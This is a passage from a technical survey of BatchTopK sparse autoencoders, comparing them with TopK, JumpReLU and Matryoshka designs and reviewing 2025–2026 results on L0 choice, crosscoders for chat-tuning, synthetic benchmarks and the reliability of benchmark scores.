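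Neel Nanda co-wrote SAEBench, the BatchTopK paper and the JumpReLU paper, *Jumping Ahead*, so his involvement gives no obvious reason to favor BatchTopK over JumpReLU. Karvonen, who led SAEBench with Can Rager, also co-wrote the main paper on Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on the benchmark. The SAEBench team released its code and SAEs, so others can repeat the evaluation.

### Meta-SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs

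Optimizing an SAE for good reconstruction at low L0 can favor latents that combine separate features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes as separate features. An SAE could learn six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, it would need only one, so L0 would be lower. An SAE with a large dictionary has room for these combinations.

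Meta-SAEs, the early use of BatchTopK that split the "Einstein" latent into parts, gave evidence of this effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a meta-SAE trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. It had 2,304 latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for rugby split into parts that included sports activities, words starting with R and references to Ireland. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-4o-mini matched descriptions of the parts to the right original latent 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

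The parts also resembled latents from smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2 Small, which suggests that many latents in a large SAE are combinations of simpler ones. But some parts made little sense. For example, the latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Nearly half the variance also remained unexplained.

Large dictionaries have a related problem, feature absorption. An SAE may have a latent for female names and another for the name "Lily". Activating both on "Lily" is redundant, so training tends to fold the female-name direction into the "Lily" latent. The female-name latent then stays off on "Lily", and a person looking at it would not guess why.

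Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - (W_{\text{dec},\,1:m}\, f_{1:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

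The main experiment used 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction uses the selected latents within its prefix. If the latent for female names is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" is not, the smallest reconstruction cannot use the "Lily" latent. Turning off the female-names latent would then raise the error, so training favors keeping it on.

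At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for plain BatchTopK. Its absorption rate, measured using the first letters of words, was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

The SAEBench results were consistent with these. Matryoshka SAEs were best or nearly best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Their advantage was clearest with 65,000 latents. It often vanished at L0 above 200, and on Pythia-160M they had no lead in spurious correlation removal. Decode Research adds that very small inner dictionaries worsen "feature hedging", in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features.

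The improvement comes from the nested loss, not from BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues also reduced absorption with the nested loss in a small artificial example that used ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK. BatchTopK kept the average L0 fixed, which made it easy to compare the two designs at equal sparsity.

### Comparing a base model with its chat version

BatchTopK also proved useful for studying what a model learns when developers fine-tune it into a chatbot. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE trained on two models together. One encoder produces a shared set of latent activations, and a separate decoder for each model reconstructs that model's activation from them. Each latent $j$ therefore has two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. Researchers had earlier found latents whose base direction had almost no length and had taken them for concepts that only the chat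 model had.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents were artifacts of the L1 penalty. The penalty for latent $j$ is

$$f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2\big)$$

so it charges for the length of both directions. If a feature is present in the base model but weaker there, training can shrink its base direction all the way to zero. A latent can also look specific to the chat model because other latents already represent the same feature in the base model. The BatchTopK crosscoder ranks latents by this same product and keeps the largest across the batch, but its loss puts no price on length.

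To find the false cases, the researchers asked how well a supposedly chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$. They looked for the scaling factor that fitted best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

They then divided it by the corresponding factor for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error showed which of the two artifacts was responsible.

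Minder and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer, but most passed. They included latents for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and requests for harmful instructions.

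The two crosscoders captured about the same amount of the difference in behavior. When the researchers added all the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model, the gap to the real chat model's predictions shrank by 59% with either crosscoder. Over the first nine tokens of a response, it shrank by 78%. BatchTopK made it easier to identify the latents responsible. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most chat-specific, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, while the bottom half closed only 6%. The same ranking was useless in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking its latents by the scaling test worked almost as well as the BatchTopK ranking.

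This is good evidence against the L1 penalty but little evidence for or against the batch-wide budget, because the main experiments did not include a TopK crosscoder, which would also have no L1 penalty. Those experiments also covered only the middle layers of small models.

### Uses in 2026

By 2026 BatchTopK had become a common starting point for new SAE designs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) keeps BatchTopK's batch-wide selection but scores latents by cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's direction, not its size. Its SAEs had 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 80, and were trained on Qwen3-8B with the dictionary_learning library.

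Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used BatchTopK both as the encoder of a new design and as a baseline. A standard SAE encodes each token separately, although a text's topic or style lasts for many tokens. Their design gives each latent a state $s_j$ that carries over from one token to the next and moves part of the way toward each new activation:

$$s_{j,t} = s_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\,(a_{j,t} - s_{j,t-1})$$

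Here $a_{j,t}$ is the BatchTopK activation at token $t$, and each latent has a learned persistence $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. The average of 20 active latents per token applies only to new activations, so more than 20 states can be non-zero at once. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states per token, its reconstruction was still within the range of the standard SAEs. Over long passages, the slowest latents also tracked prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model.

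Outside language models, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied a small BatchTopK SAE to a model that generates candidate drug molecules. In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs on two protein models, RoseTTAFold3 and RFdiffusion3, to look for latents that respond to hazardous proteins such as toxins. The SAEs explained 96.9% of the variance and had no dead latents.

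In one layer of RFdiffusion3, a simple classifier separated hazardous from harmless proteins better with SAE latents than with the original activations. Its score rose from 0.763 to 0.817, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the data set had only 275 pairs of proteins, and the scores varied by more than 0.1 between test groups. In the other four layers that Yu and Olson examined, the latents performed about the same as the original activations or slightly worse on these proteins. Their first attempts to steer RFdiffusion3 with the latents had no effect.

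## 2025 and 2026: whether better reconstruction means better features

The 2024 tests measured how closely BatchTopK reconstructed activations at a fixed L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this measure can favor the worse SAE. If $k$ is smaller than the number of features active on a typical token, an SAE that mixes features together can have lower reconstruction error than one that has learned every feature correctly.

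### Why a small k rewards mixing

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from features they chose. Their main toy model had 50 features with perpendicular directions, and some features tended to appear together or apart. On average, 11 were active at once, a number they call the true L0. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct. At 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the SAE's squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0.

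An example from their proof shows how mixing two features in one latent can reduce the average error. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens, features 1 and 2 appear together on another 40%, and the rest have neither. Each feature has strength 1 when present, and the SAE may use one latent per token. A latent that points along feature 1 makes no error when feature 1 is alone, but it misses feature 2 when both are present. That gives an error of 1 on those tokens and an average error of 0.4. Tilting the latent toward feature 2, so that it mixes the two directions in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4, raises the error to 0.31 on tokens with feature 1 alone but lowers it to 0.08 on tokens with both. The average error drops to 0.15.

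With a second latent, the error could even reach zero if one latent represented feature 1 and the other represented the combination. The same incentive favors giving "blue square" its own latent.

The general argument considers a very small tilt. Let $v_i$ and $v_j$ be the true directions of two features and $g_i$ and $g_j$ their strengths, and tilt latent $i$ slightly toward feature $j$:

$$d_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{v_i + \varepsilon v_j}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

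On some tokens, latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but latent $j$ misses the cut. Call this event $A$. There the tilt recovers a little of feature $j$, and the error falls by about $2\varepsilon g_i g_j$. On other tokens the tilt does harm, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small. The slope of the average loss at the correct dictionary is therefore

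$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j \mid A]$$

This is negative if $A$ ever happens, so training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in a smaller model with five features and a true L0 of 2. When they started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents, its latents became mixtures of features.

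The proof covers an SAE without bias terms, in which the tilt reduces reconstruction error even for unrelated features. In the trained SAEs, however, uncorrelated features did not mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. The bias terms probably explain the difference. They already supply each feature's average contribution, so mixing another feature into a latent reduces the error only if the latent's activation helps predict whether that feature is above or below its average.

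The damage from too low an L0 is also hard to undo. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training still learned the right features, but those that started at 2 and rose to 11 never fully recovered.

### What this does to the 2024 comparisons

The December 2024 tests used $k$ values of 16, 32 and 64. For the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. If they are correct, all the Gemma comparisons used L0 values low enough that mixing features in a latent reduces reconstruction error. BatchTopK's lower error could then have come from better features, a better allocation of active latents among tokens, or more mixing, and reconstruction scores do not distinguish these explanations. SAEBench found that the leading designs reconstructed about equally well at L0 between 100 and 500, so BatchTopK's reconstruction advantage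 mostly disappears in the recommended range.

Taken strictly, the proof suggests that BatchTopK mixes features less than TopK does. Even when $k$ equals the true average number of active features, some tokens have more than $k$, and TopK has to leave features out on each of them. BatchTopK can give those tokens extra latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they expected their results to apply to it.

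### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Without known features, a researcher needs some other sign that L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another. With $m$ latents, the metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If many latents have absorbed part of the same extra feature, their directions overlap. For example, two otherwise perpendicular latents that contain it with weights 0.3 and 0.4 have a cosine similarity of 0.12 instead of 0. In the toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0.

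They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and tested them on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks. In both models $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near that L0. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The metric is better for ruling out a bad L0 than for finding the best one. On layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range above 200. It also tracked probing performance less closely at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise using it alongside other tests, and think it is most useful in fields such as biology, where labelled probing tasks may not exist. An L0 of 200 will not suit every SAE. When they gave the 50-feature toy model an SAE with only 25 latents, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because a narrower dictionary represents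 fewer features.

### JumpReLU at high L0

The same tests showed the clearest difference yet between BatchTopK and JumpReLU. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion training tokens per SAE, the two designs behaved alike at low L0. At L0 values well above the best range, JumpReLU did much better at sparse probing, and its decoder directions stayed more distinct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the cause is BatchTopK's single threshold, since JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each latent. Different latents need different cutoffs, so one average L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, they found signs of both problems. Most projections of the data onto the latents had become cleaner than at an L0 of 200, but a separate group had become very large.

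BatchTopK has a partial substitute for separate thresholds. A latent with a lower encoder bias needs a stronger signal to be selected, but the lower bias also shrinks its activation, as in a ReLU SAE. The encoder biases varied much more in the BatchTopK SAEs than in the JumpReLU SAEs, which fits this explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the two designs also differ in their training losses. The JumpReLU SAEs used Anthropic's version, in which the threshold and the other weights receive gradients together.

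In the toy model, Anthropic's version of JumpReLU also settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients. Although JumpReLU doesn't give direct control over L0, letting L0 move toward the true value during training may be safer than fixing it exactly at a value that could be wrong.

### Two conflicting results on artificial data

A toy model with 50 features is far simpler than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger one, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It includes correlated features and hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. On average, 34 features are active at once.

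The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each setting. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were about equal in both reconstruction and feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, although they reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed even better and recovered features even less well.

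Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same data and got a very different ranking. They also included TopK, which the benchmark's creators had left out:

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Feature recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Feature recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
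| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The conflict comes partly from how the two groups score recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each of the 4,096 latents with a different feature and average the similarity of the pairs, which leaves out unpaired features. Korznikov and colleagues instead find the nearest latent for every feature and average over all the features, so rare features count as much as common ones. That may lower the scores of Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested loss prioritizes common, general features.

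The dictionaries probably differed in size too. Korznikov and colleagues say only that they reused the settings of their earlier experiments, in which the SAE had as many latents as there were features. If there were 4,096 latents and each matched one feature perfectly, three quarters of the features would resemble a latent only by chance, and the score would be about 0.35. Spreading each latent evenly over four features would raise the score to about 0.5. TopK scored 0.825, so its dictionary was probably much larger. A design that does well with a latent for every feature may not do well when there are fewer latents than features, as is likely in a language model.

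BatchTopK's reconstruction score in the table also looks suspicious. Any selection that gives each token exactly 20 latents also satisfies BatchTopK's budget, so BatchTopK should be able to reconstruct at least about as well as TopK. Here it explained ten percentage points less of the variance, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Korznikov and colleagues do not say how long they trained for this test, and they report one score per setting with no spread across seeds. The five-seed result is stronger evidence that BatchTopK and JumpReLU are about equal, but it does not cover TopK.

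TopK also did best on another synthetic data set. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. The researchers attribute TopK's lead to its strict limit on active latents per token, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. If so, the flexibility that helps BatchTopK reconstruct its inputs can also make the true features harder to find.

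### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues next asked whether the usual tests on language models can tell learned features from random ones. They trained ordinary SAEs and three handicapped versions. One had a frozen decoder with random directions, and another a frozen random encoder. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or higher. For BatchTopK at an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three seeds were:

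| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, nearly the same as the trained SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores do not prove an SAE has found real features.

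Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing, so "match" is too strong. No single baseline did well on everything. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal of a real feature, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its full length. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces that component to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score only to 0.637. The narrow gaps are still a serious problem for the tests, since a modest improvement from one SAE design to another is often smaller than the gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one.

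TopK showed the same pattern on Gemma, so its lead on artificial data did not turn into a clearer advantage over random parts.

### Which differences exceed the noise

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) measured how much SAEBench scores vary by chance. Chanin ran each test five times on one trained SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated the smallest difference between two single-run scores that would be reliable at the 95% level. For probing with one latent, that difference was 0.035, but it fell to 0.004 in a newer version of the test that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. It was 0.016 for automated interpretability and 0.083 for targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents removed, the latter nearly as large as the average score. These figures exclude the further variation from training a new SAE.

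By this standard, ordinary BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs are hard to tell apart. In Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAEs, the two designs had the same explained variance to three decimal places at all three sites. Their one-latent probing scores differed by 0.007 to 0.032, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.026 to 0.039.

JumpReLU's lead at high L0 is more credible because it comes from probing on over 100 data sets, the kind of test Chanin found most reliable. However, each probe used 16 latents. At that setting in the audit, the winner among four similar Matryoshka SAEs changed with every training seed, so only a large gap like JumpReLU's would be meaningful.

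The audit weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. They led on five SAEBench metrics, but Chanin advises researchers to stop using two of these, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests got worse as training went on. On artificial data, an SAE with perfect features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit did not cover feature absorption, but the gap between Matryoshka and BatchTopK on that metric is several times larger than the noise in any test the audit covered.

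Reconstruction error separated SAEs more clearly than any of the quality metrics, which helps explain why researchers kept relying on it. Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, SynthSAEBench and *Sparse but Wrong*, so these findings are less independent than they may appear.

### Do two SAEs learn the same latents?

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one between the two SAEs in each comparison. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same match by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with both cosine similarities above 0.7.

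For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the shared fraction was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full run. Two BatchTopK SAEs can therefore reconstruct about equally well while most of their latents differ by this standard.

ReLU SAEs shared more latents with their full run than BatchTopK SAEs did, from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million. This is only weak evidence that BatchTopK is less reproducible. Several of the ReLU SAEs on Gemma had between 840 and 1,400 active latents per token, compared with a target of 80 or 160 for BatchTopK, and latents that activate more often get more training from the same text. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched ReLU pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index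 in both dictionaries, which is unlikely to be chance. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared starting weights, and SAEs with different random starts could have less in common.

### Doing without a fixed k

If the right L0 is unknown and a wrong one does lasting harm, an SAE that sets its L0 automatically would be useful. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting $k$ during training to minimize $c_{\text{dec}}$, starting with a high $k$ to avoid the damage from a low L0. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models. They also discuss an earlier design, the Approximate Feature Activation SAE, which adds latents for each token until their combined length is close to that of the activation. It tends to use far more latents than most researchers consider practical.

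In October 2026, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues dropped both $k$ and the encoder in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Their model, BeFOND, learns a prior probability that each latent is active and then revises these probabilities over several steps for each input. As one latent accounts for part of the activation, the evidence for latents with similar directions falls. BatchTopK has no such step, so it may keep two nearly parallel latents where one would be enough.

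On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND beat BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs at sparse probing and RAVEL. Its scores kept improving as the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, while the other designs' scores mostly leveled off. At the largest size, it matched Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs in probing after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. These results suggest that encoding each token in a single pass, as BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU all do, may limit feature quality more than the rule for choosing the active latents.
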